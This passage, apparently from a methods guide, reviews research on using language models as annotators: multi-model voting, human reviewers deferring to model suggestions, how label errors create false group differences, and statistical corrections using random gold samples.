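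The material was 2,770 code snippets, ten from each of 277 programming languages. At level 1, the annotator decides whether a snippet is JavaScript, and at level 2, whether it belongs to a broad field such as web development. Level 3 has five fixed categories, including frontend, backend and database. At level 4, the annotator must propose a new category for snippets that fit none of these.

Each model labelled the snippets separately with the same prompt. A person then reviewed items where the models disagreed or had low confidence. Two experienced developers annotated the snippets to produce the gold labels, and a third resolved their conflicts. The developers could use AI tools, which may have brought the gold labels closer to the models' labels.

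| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single models | 98.1–98.6% | 91.7–92.9% | 62.1–85.7% | 29.9–45.2% |
| Items a person reviewed | 0% | 6.7% | 33.3% | 67.2% |
| Accuracy of automatic labels | 99.1% | 95.2% | 91.5% | 83.6% |
| Accuracy of reviewed labels | – | 96.7% | 100% | 96.0% |
| Reported total accuracy | 98.1% | 95.5% | 94.1% | 85.5% |

Yuan and colleagues point out that the combined system almost doubled the best single model's accuracy at level 4, from 45.2% to 85.5%. But people reviewed 67.2% of the system's items and none of the single model's. If the reviewers had instead labelled a random 67.2% of the items with the same 96% accuracy, and the best single model had labelled the rest, the overall accuracy would have been about 79%. Most of the improvement therefore came from human work.

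The models' agreement was somewhat informative, because the items they agreed on were easier than average. Even so, when all three models agreed at level 4, they were right only 83.6% of the time, and only occasional random checks would have led anyone to review the wrong labels.

The level 4 figures also don't fit together. Weighting the two parts by their share of the items gives

$$0.328 \times 83.6 + 0.672 \times 96.0 \approx 91.9\%$$

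and the reported total is 85.5%. Level 1 has a smaller gap of the same kind, with a total of 98.1% and automatic labels at 99.1%, although nobody reviewed anything. The paper doesn't explain either difference. Level 4 also seems to rest on only 201 snippets, and the 83.6% has a margin of 11.7 points either way.

Open categories also make voting harder because models can use different names for the same category. The level 4 labels included both "hardware description" and "HDL programming", which mean much the same thing. A program that compares the wording would treat them as a disagreement and send the item to a person. Someone therefore has to decide which names are equivalent before models can vote on open categories.

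### Where voting has helped

*Majority Rules* (Kamen and Kamen, 2025) reports the most favourable result. Ten models labelled 8,660 texts using an advertising industry list of 698 categories, and each text could belong to several. The best single model had an F1 score of 0.55. Combining three models raised the score to 0.76, and combining all ten raised it to 0.92.

Much of this gain is due to the task, in which single models assigned too many categories. Claude 3.5 found 79% of the correct categories, but only 46% of those it assigned were correct. In one passage from a fantasy novel, a character says "It's genetic!", and one model added "Genetics". Others added "Pop Culture" or "Religion & Spirituality". Few models added the same extra category, so the combined result kept only "Fiction" and "Young Adult Literature", which matched the human labels.

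The size of the gain is less certain. Kamen and Kamen chose the threshold for keeping a category on the same 8,660 texts they used for the final score, which tends to inflate that score. They also report an accuracy of 1.00 with a recall (the share of correct categories found) of 0.45, but by the paper's definition, accuracy can't exceed recall.

In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) report smaller gains on posts about the 2024 US election. Six models labelled nearly 100,000 posts, and crowd workers labelled 1,000 of them for comparison. The table shows agreement (kappa) with the crowd workers' majority label for three of the five categories. The last column averages over different groups of three models.

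| Category | Average single model | Best single model | Vote of three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Hate speech | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Speculation | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.31 |

The vote did better than a typical model but no better than the best one, and a vote of five models did slightly worse than a vote of three. The crowd workers often disagreed, especially about satire and speculation, so their majority label is an uncertain standard. For the other two categories, sensationalism and satire, the paper prints identical figures for every individual model, which looks like a copying error.

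In *Council of LLMs* (Sharma, Jain and colleagues, 2026), several models together did not beat the best single model at labelling propaganda, although reasoning models gained from working in a group. The models tended to label text as propaganda when human annotators did not, and a vote can't correct a bias that most of the models share. Combining models with human input gave the highest accuracy. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which an ensemble alone was not enough, but pairing two models with opposite biases improved the results.

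Several copies of one model add even less than several different models. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three annotators and a fourth agent that checked their work, all running on the same model. Across seven datasets, this arrangement was 0.2 to 2.9 points more accurate than a single agent that reasoned step by step, but it required at least four calls per item.

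These results are compatible. Voting removes errors that only one model makes, such as stray categories, and it protects a project that cannot tell which model is best. A project with a gold sample can often do as well by testing several models and using the best one, which also costs less to run.

### Voting against hallucination and sycophancy

A vote can remove a hallucinated label if the other models abstain. In Wang and Song's audit with famous names, GPT-5.6 Luna often filled in a remembered occupation, while Claude and Gemini always answered "cannot determine". A majority vote among the three would have rejected all of those occupations. This works only if the program counts "cannot determine" as a vote. If it treats that answer as missing data, Luna's label, such as "actor", is the only vote and wins.

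The vote fails when two of the three models give the same label without support from the text. Models have usually learned the same facts about a famous person, so their unsupported labels will tend to match. Luna, Claude and Gemini all sometimes inferred gender from a first name, for example, and a vote would keep some of those inferences. When every model is likely to have learned a fact about the person, unanimous agreement is weak evidence that the text supports the label.

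Sycophancy is harder to outvote because a cue in a shared prompt reaches every model, so adding models is no substitute for removing the cue. Suppose three models with independent errors are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no task, which makes their majority right 97.2% of the time. If a colleague's wrong suggestion in the prompt lowers each model's accuracy to 40%, the majority's accuracy falls to 35.2%, a drop of 62 points compared with 50 for each model. The share of items that all three models label wrong, with no disagreement to flag them for human review, rises from 0.1% to 21.6%.

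A second model that sees the first model's label and rationale before it answers may adopt them. Similarly, GPT-4.1 corrected only half as many wrong labels when the prompt contained the old ones. The same risk arises when models discuss an item. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had groups of three models label 1,000 items from finance, law and biomedicine. When the labels differed, each model read the others' labels and reasoning and then answered again, for up to two rounds.

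Discussion among the models raised accuracy on all five datasets and did better than a simple vote on their first answers. It also produced almost perfect agreement, with fewer than ten items unresolved, but accuracy rose much less than agreement. Tseng and colleagues assume that a group can reach the right label only if at least one model starts with it, and the groups' accuracy was often below that limit.

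The researchers traced how labels changed during discussion on a dataset of legal decisions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reasoning model in the group, rarely changed its first label, whether right or wrong. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs more readily, but sometimes abandoned correct ones. When one model keeps its labels and the others change theirs to match, the final agreement mostly reflects the first model's labels. A project that uses discussion should keep the labels from before the discussion, because only those show how far the models agreed independently.

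### Reviewers who see the model's label first

People can also defer to a model. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 crowd workers. The main experiment used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic, with a codebook of 20 labels. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, while others saw no suggestions.

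| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested labels that the human majority also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the resulting human labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Excerpts labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

The ranges cover different ways of presenting the suggestions, and the last two rows come from the version that showed them as plain text. People adopted most of the suggestions even in a version that stated they came from AI. People with suggestions were more confident in their work but no faster. They may have spent part of the extra time answering an added question about whether the suggestions were helpful.

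GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, but its score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 because the human labels had moved towards the model's. A project that builds its gold sample by having people approve a model's labels would overestimate that model in the same way. The effect can also alter a study's findings. Basing decisions on data was the least common personal motive for vaccination when people labelled without suggestions, but it tied for second most common when they were given suggestions.

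Some of the suggestions may have been right and drawn attention to labels the crowd workers had overlooked. The experiment can't settle this because it had no expert labels. Trained coders might also resist suggestions better than crowd workers. But even a good suggestion makes the reviewer's label less independent. If five reviewers see the same suggestion, they will also agree with each other more, whether or not the label is right.

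In the study by Yuan and colleagues, reviewers saw the models' labels, reasoning and points of disagreement before deciding. The reviewed labels were still 96 to 100% accurate, so seeing the models' output evidently didn't make them unreliable. But the models had usually disagreed on the items under review, which gave reviewers competing suggestions to weigh. Reviewers who see only one model's label may be more inclined to accept it.

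The remedy is to hide the model's label until the reviewer has chosen one. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) followed this order at the language-learning company Duolingo. Annotators labelled short sentences in eleven languages for what they suggest about the speaker, such as age group or diet. The researchers used earlier disagreements between models and old labels to choose which sentences needed fresh labels, but the annotators labelled these themselves before anyone considered a model's output. A senior expert then reviewed some of the remaining disagreements and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

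A small project can do the same with two people. The first labels each selected item from the text and codebook alone, and a program compares the result with the model's label. Where they differ, the second person sees both labels in random order, without knowing which came from the model. The selected items should include some, unmarked, on which all the models agreed. This keeps the reviewer from assuming that every item is a suspected error, and lets the project estimate how many unanimous labels are wrong. Hiding the model's suggestions probably adds little time, since showing them saved none in the New York experiment.

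## Deciding whether the labels can be used

Wrong labels are more likely to lead a researcher to a wrong conclusion when they are more common in one of the groups being compared, so a dataset with few errors can be more misleading than one with many.

### How label errors create a difference between groups

In this invented example, a researcher asks whether opposition politicians give more hostile speeches than government politicians. In fact, 20% of the speeches on each side are hostile. The model correctly labels 90% of the hostile speeches on each side (a sensitivity of 0.9). It also correctly labels 90% of the government's non-hostile speeches, but only 80% of the opposition's (specificities of 0.9 and 0.8).

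| | Government | Opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile speeches labelled hostile | 0.20 × 0.9 = 18% | 0.20 × 0.9 = 18% |
| Other speeches labelled hostile | 0.80 × 0.1 = 8% | 0.80 × 0.2 = 16% |
| All speeches labelled hostile | 26% | 34% |

The labels show a gap of 8 points where none exists, although 90% of the government labels and 82% of the opposition labels are correct. With 10,000 speeches per side, the margin of error on the gap is only 1.3 points, so the gap would be highly significant in a standard test. Labelling more speeches would make the false result look even more certain. If the true shares were 22% for the government and 18% for the opposition, the labels would show 27.6% and 32.6%, which reverses the difference.

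Errors that affect both groups equally do less harm. If the true share is $\pi$, the share that the model labels hostile is

$$\pi \cdot \text{sens} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{spec}) = (1-\text{spec}) + \pi\,(\text{sens}+\text{spec}-1)$$

When both groups have the same sensitivity and specificity, the first term cancels, and the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by (sens + spec − 1). If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, a true gap of 10 points appears as 8 points, and a true gap of 0 stays 0.

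Hallucination and sycophancy can easily affect one group more than another. In Wang and Song's audit, GPT-5.6 Luna filled in occupations from memory 17 points more often for famous names than for invented ones. A study that used such labels to compare how often texts mention the jobs of famous and unknown people would find a 17-point gap even if none of the texts mentioned a job. In the speech example, specificity could fall for the opposition alone if the prompt includes "We expect opposition speeches to be more hostile" or if the model learned in training that the party is combative.

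### How often wrong labels change a conclusion

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann and colleagues collected 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets, using several prompts per task. They wrote 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos. For each hypothesis, they ran one regression on the human labels and others on the models' labels, then checked whether the conclusions matched. The table shows results for the best and worst models and for labels assigned at random.

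| Error | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant difference where the human labels show none | 26.3% | 25.8% | 8.0% |
| No significant difference where the human labels show one | 31.7% | 59.1% | 93.0% |
| Significant difference in the opposite direction | 4.3% | 15.7% | 4.3% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31.2% | 50.3% | 52.6% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the three rows above it. It gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, so the range of 31 to 50% isn't an estimate of how many published findings are wrong.

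An analysis that uses random labels misses almost every real difference between two groups but seldom finds a false one. GPT-4o's labels led to false differences three times as often, which suggests that its errors often fell unevenly on the two groups. The researchers also added random errors to the human labels until they were only as accurate as a model's. For several models and tasks, the model's labels still led to more wrong conclusions than these altered human labels.

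High accuracy therefore gave only partial protection. One task had an F1 score of 0.96 and a 16% risk of a wrong conclusion, while another had an F1 score of 0.93 and a 50% risk. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by 41% on average.

Some of the mismatches are less serious than they sound. A difference that just misses significance with the human labels and just reaches it with the model's counts as an error, even if the two estimates are almost equal. Error rates came close to 70% for results near the significance threshold. The models are also old, and the limit of 20 tokens per answer was too short for reasoning. However, the researchers removed items on which the human annotators disagreed, so real projects will contain harder texts.

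Anyone judging another team's labels should also ask which models and prompts the team tried. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 69.7%.

Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu found similar instability when they relabelled the data from 14 published political science studies with 15 models and repeated the original analyses. The results varied widely and often changed the original conclusions (Yang, 2025). Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was between 0.12 and 0.41 with the original labels, and between 0.16 and 0.69 for pairs of models (*Yang, Wang, Zhou & Xu (2025) — LLM Annotation Evaluation*). In 37% of cases, the new estimate differed in sign or significance (*LLM Choice Changes Research Conclusions 37% of the Time*). Some estimates went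 from strongly negative to strongly positive when only the model changed.

Yang and colleagues found less agreement between models and the original labels than Nakamura and colleagues found between models and people on their easier tasks, where agreement was 0.47 to 0.64 for all but the oldest model. But Nakamura and colleagues gave people and models the same codebook, while Yang and colleagues compared models with each study's original labels, some of which came from older classification software. A changed conclusion in Yang and colleagues' study may therefore mean that the original labels were wrong.

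Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, show on three datasets that the choice of measurement can flip the sign of a regression coefficient. They also warn that changing a few labels on influential items can shift an estimate even when the F1 score stays the same. Repeating the final analysis with the labels from each run is safer than comparing accuracy scores alone.

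### How much of this is hallucination or sycophancy

The errors in these studies cannot be divided into hallucinated, sycophantic and other wrong labels without the tests described earlier for text support and for cues.

Baumann and colleagues took their prompts from earlier studies and annotation guidelines and varied the wording without changing the meaning, so deference to a suggested label is unlikely to explain much of the variation between prompts. Memory may have contributed more. About half of the hypotheses compared texts that contain a keyword, such as "Trump", with texts that don't, and a model's associations with that word could affect the labels in only one group. Masking the keyword and labelling the texts again would test this.

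Yang and colleagues used identical prompts for all models, so their results show that models apply the same instructions differently. The differences could come from misread rules, vague concepts or unsupported content. The 31 to 50% and 37% figures are best read as warnings about label errors of every kind.

### Comparing the model with a human coder

A team that would otherwise hire people can test whether the model labels about as well as they would. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides a statistical test for this, which requires at least three people to each label the same 50 to 100 items.

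1. Leave out one annotator, here called Anna, and use the others' labels as the reference.
2. On each item, check whether the model's label or Anna's is closer to the reference. A tie counts in favour of both.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the model did at least as well as Anna, and the share on which Anna did at least as well as the model.
4. Test whether the model's share is above Anna's share minus an allowance. The allowance reflects the time and money that the model saves.
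5. Repeat this for each annotator and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose the model and Anna tie on 80 of 100 items, the model is closer on 8, and Anna is closer on 12. Counting ties for both, their shares are 88% and 92%. The model trails by 4 points, with a standard error of about 4.5 points, so it easily succeeds if the allowance is 20 points.

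Calderon and colleagues tried six models with four ways of prompting on ten datasets, and at least one combination passed on nine of them. This is encouraging, especially since the models were GPT-4o and others from the same period, but trying 24 combinations makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. A project that tests many prompts should retest the best one on new items.

The basic test can pass a model that never detects a rare label. If three coders all agree that 10 of 100 posts are harassment, a model that labels every post "not harassment" ties with each coder on 90 posts and loses on 10. It trails by 10 points with a standard error of 3, so it passes if the allowance is 20 points, even though it found no harassment. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of the test for unbalanced labels.

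The test also compares the model only with the people who took part, so careless coders make it easier to pass. Coders who recognise the same famous names as the model may also label from memory, and the test would then miss the problem. A sample of 100 items is too small to show whether errors differ between groups. With 50 speeches per side, the researcher would have about 40 non-hostile speeches on each side to estimate specificity. The difference between specificities of 0.9 and 0.8 would then have a margin of error of more than 15 percentage points. With 500 speeches per side, the margin falls to about 5 points.

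### Separating a vague task from a weak model

If the model falls short, the team needs to know whether a better model or prompt would help. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for ordered scales, such as marks from 1 to 5. After the team settles the gold labels, two new annotators with relevant expertise label a small sample using the same instructions as the model. The team then counts labels one step from the gold label, which often reflect a borderline case, separately from those two or more steps away, which suggest a misunderstood concept.

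For each kind of error, let $P_M$ be the model's rate and $P_H$ the new annotators' rate. The part of the model's rate that the method attributes to the task is

$$\frac{P_H}{P_H+P_M}\cdot P_M$$

and the rest counts as the model's own. The table gives an invented example.

| Distance from the gold label | Model's errors | New annotators' errors | Attributed to the task | Attributed to the model |
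|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 24% | 12% | 8% | 16% |
| Two or more steps | 6% | 2% | 1.5% | 4.5% |

Most of the errors here count as the model's own, so another model or prompt is worth trying. If the new annotators had made nearly all the same errors, it would be better to start with the codebook.

The method assumes that a vague task misleads people and models alike, and that the new annotators' errors come from vagueness, not carelessness. The formula is also rough. If the model and the annotators are both one step off on 12% of the items, it still attributes half of the model's errors to the model, even though the model did no worse than the annotators. And because it uses only overall rates, it can't show whether the people and the model erred on the same items.

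Comparing model and human labels item by item gives better evidence. Nakamura and colleagues called a text clear if two of their three coders agreed on it, and then compared the models with the third coder. On the easier tasks, the models' average agreement with that coder was about 0.89 for clear texts and 0.66 for the others. Specialists also agreed less on texts that divided the models. They agreed with one another 93% of the time where the models agreed most, and 60% where the models agreed least.

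Some texts may have no single right label even under a good codebook. Nakamura and colleagues propose a range of possible results for these texts. For example, if 18% of government speeches are clearly hostile and another 10% are ambiguous, the true share is between 18 and 28%, depending on how one counts the ambiguous speeches. If 20% of opposition speeches are clearly hostile and another 10% are ambiguous, the range is 20 to 30%. The opposition could then be anywhere from 8 percentage points less hostile than the government to 12 points more hostile, so the labels don't show which side is more hostile.

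To avoid reviewing every text, the researchers use disagreement among models as a first guide to which texts are ambiguous, then correct it with human judgements on a random sample. The basic version assumes that the labels on clear texts are right. But when models use a memory shortcut, a text can look clear because they all know the same fact and therefore agree, so these ranges don't protect against that error.

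### Correcting an estimate with a random gold sample

Even a biased model can be useful if researchers measure its bias and subtract it. They draw a random gold sample from the full dataset, calculate how far the model's labels are off on average, and adjust the overall result. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this in its simplest form:

$$\text{corrected share} = \text{model's share in all texts} + \text{average of (gold − model) in the sample}$$

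with 1 for "hostile" and 0 for "not hostile".

In the speech example, suppose people label a random 500 of the 10,000 speeches on each side. On average, they would find these errors:

| | Government | Opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches the model wrongly labelled hostile | 40 | 80 |
| Hostile speeches the model missed | 10 | 10 |
| Average of (gold − model) | −30/500 = −6 points | −70/500 = −14 points |
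| Corrected share | 26 − 6 = 20% | 34 − 14 = 20% |

The false gap disappears. A real sample would not match these averages exactly, so the corrected gap has a margin of error that depends mainly on the size of the gold sample.

Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues introduced in the same year, extends the idea to regressions and to samples in which some items have a higher chance of selection. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, describe the value it assigns to each text *i*:

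$$\tilde{Y}_i = \hat{g}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - \hat{g}_i)$$

Here $\hat{g}_i$ predicts the gold label from the model's label and other known facts, and the researchers fit it on part of the gold sample. $Y_i$ is the gold label, $R_i$ is 1 if the text is in the gold sample and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the text's chance of selection. If people label 5% of the texts at random, each gold text stands for 20 texts, so the formula multiplies its prediction error by 20. The researchers then use $\tilde{Y}_i$ in place of the label in their analysis.

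The table compares the options for the speech example.

| Method | Average estimate of the gap | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Model's 20,000 labels, uncorrected | 8 points | ±1.3 |
| 1,000 gold labels alone | 0 | ±5.0 |
| Simple correction | 0 | ±4.5 |
| Correction with fitted predictions | 0 | ±3.8 |

The last method is about as precise as using 1,720 gold labels without the model. It saves human work, but far less than one might expect from the number of machine labels. It would probably miss a true gap of 2 or 3 points.

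Larger tests show the same trade-off. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, corrections reduced false positives to the intended rate but raised the share of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. Yang advises having at least 600 to 1,000 gold labels before relying on design-based supervised learning. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recover much of the lost precision by combining several open models before applying the correction.

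Researchers shouldn't just replace the model's labels where gold labels exist and keep the rest. In the example, this would correct the labels for 5% of the speeches and leave a false gap of 7.6 points. Baumann and colleagues found false-positive rates of 30 to 40% when model and gold labels were mixed this way, compared with about 10% for 100 human labels alone.

The correction also requires every text to have a known, nonzero chance of entering the gold sample. A team can review half of the doubtful texts and 5% of the others, because the formula can weight them accordingly. If it reviews only the doubtful texts, it learns nothing about the confident ones, where many memory shortcuts occur.

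### When the gold sample shares the model's errors

All of these procedures depend on accurate gold labels. If the human coders in the speech example repeated half of the model's false "hostile" labels, their sample would put the shares at 24% for the government and 28% for the opposition. The correction would move the estimates to those figures, leaving a false gap of 4 points. If the coders repeated all of the model's false labels, the full 8-point gap would return, and humans would appear to have confirmed it. The margin of error would not reveal the problem in either case, because it covers only sampling error.

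Coders may repeat the model's errors because they have seen its labels, as the crowd workers in New York did when they adopted most of GPT-4's suggestions. Their own expectations about the text may also lead them to the same errors. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) cites several studies in which party names influenced human coders' decisions. If a codebook covers only the words of a speech, the gold coders should not see the party's name, the model's label or the study's hypothesis. Agreement among coders can't replace these precautions, since people with the same expectations will tend to agree.

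Ordinary mistakes by coders also carry over into the corrected result. Chew and Williams propose a second round of checking for this. Ordinary coders label a random sample, and an expert labels a random part of that sample. The expert's labels correct the coders', and the corrected labels then correct the model's:

$$\tilde{Y}_i = \hat{g}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(\hat{\mu}_i-\hat{g}_i) + \frac{R_iV_i}{\pi_i\rho_i}\,(A_i-\hat{\mu}_i)$$

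Here, $A_i$ is the expert's label and $\hat{\mu}_i$ is a prediction of that label that also uses the ordinary coders' labels. $V_i$ is 1 if the expert checked the item, and $\rho_i$ is the chance that an item in the coders' sample goes to the expert.

In simulations with 50,000 items, ordinary coders labelled about 10% and experts checked 10 to 25% of those. When the ordinary labels contained useful information, the typical error of the estimate was 10 to 17% lower than with the expert labels alone, and the confidence intervals remained reliable. The method treats the expert's label as correct, so an expert who fills in facts from memory would still bias the result.

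### Choosing what to do with the labels

Whether the labels can be used depends on their purpose and on the size of the expected effect. A statistical correction can repair an average or a regression, but it doesn't identify which posts the model misjudged, which a moderator would need to know. Errors that could create a 3-point gap may be harmless when the expected difference is 30 points but invalidate the study when it is 4. If trained coders can't agree even after revising the codebook, the team should redefine the concept before choosing an annotator.

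| Decision | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Accept the labels | The prompt contains no cues, the tests with silent texts and suggested labels find almost no errors, and the model does about as well as a trained coder. Its errors in each group are too few to affect the conclusion. |
| Accept them with correction | The errors could affect the conclusion, but the project needs only totals, averages or regressions. It has an independent, random gold sample that is large enough for a useful margin. |
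| Send part to people | Individual labels matter, and most errors fall on items that the team can identify, such as one category or texts on which models disagree. Random checks find few errors among the rest. |
| Do not use a single model | Confident labels are often wrong, and a correction would be too imprecise or wouldn't suit the purpose. The same applies if the team can't obtain independent gold labels. |
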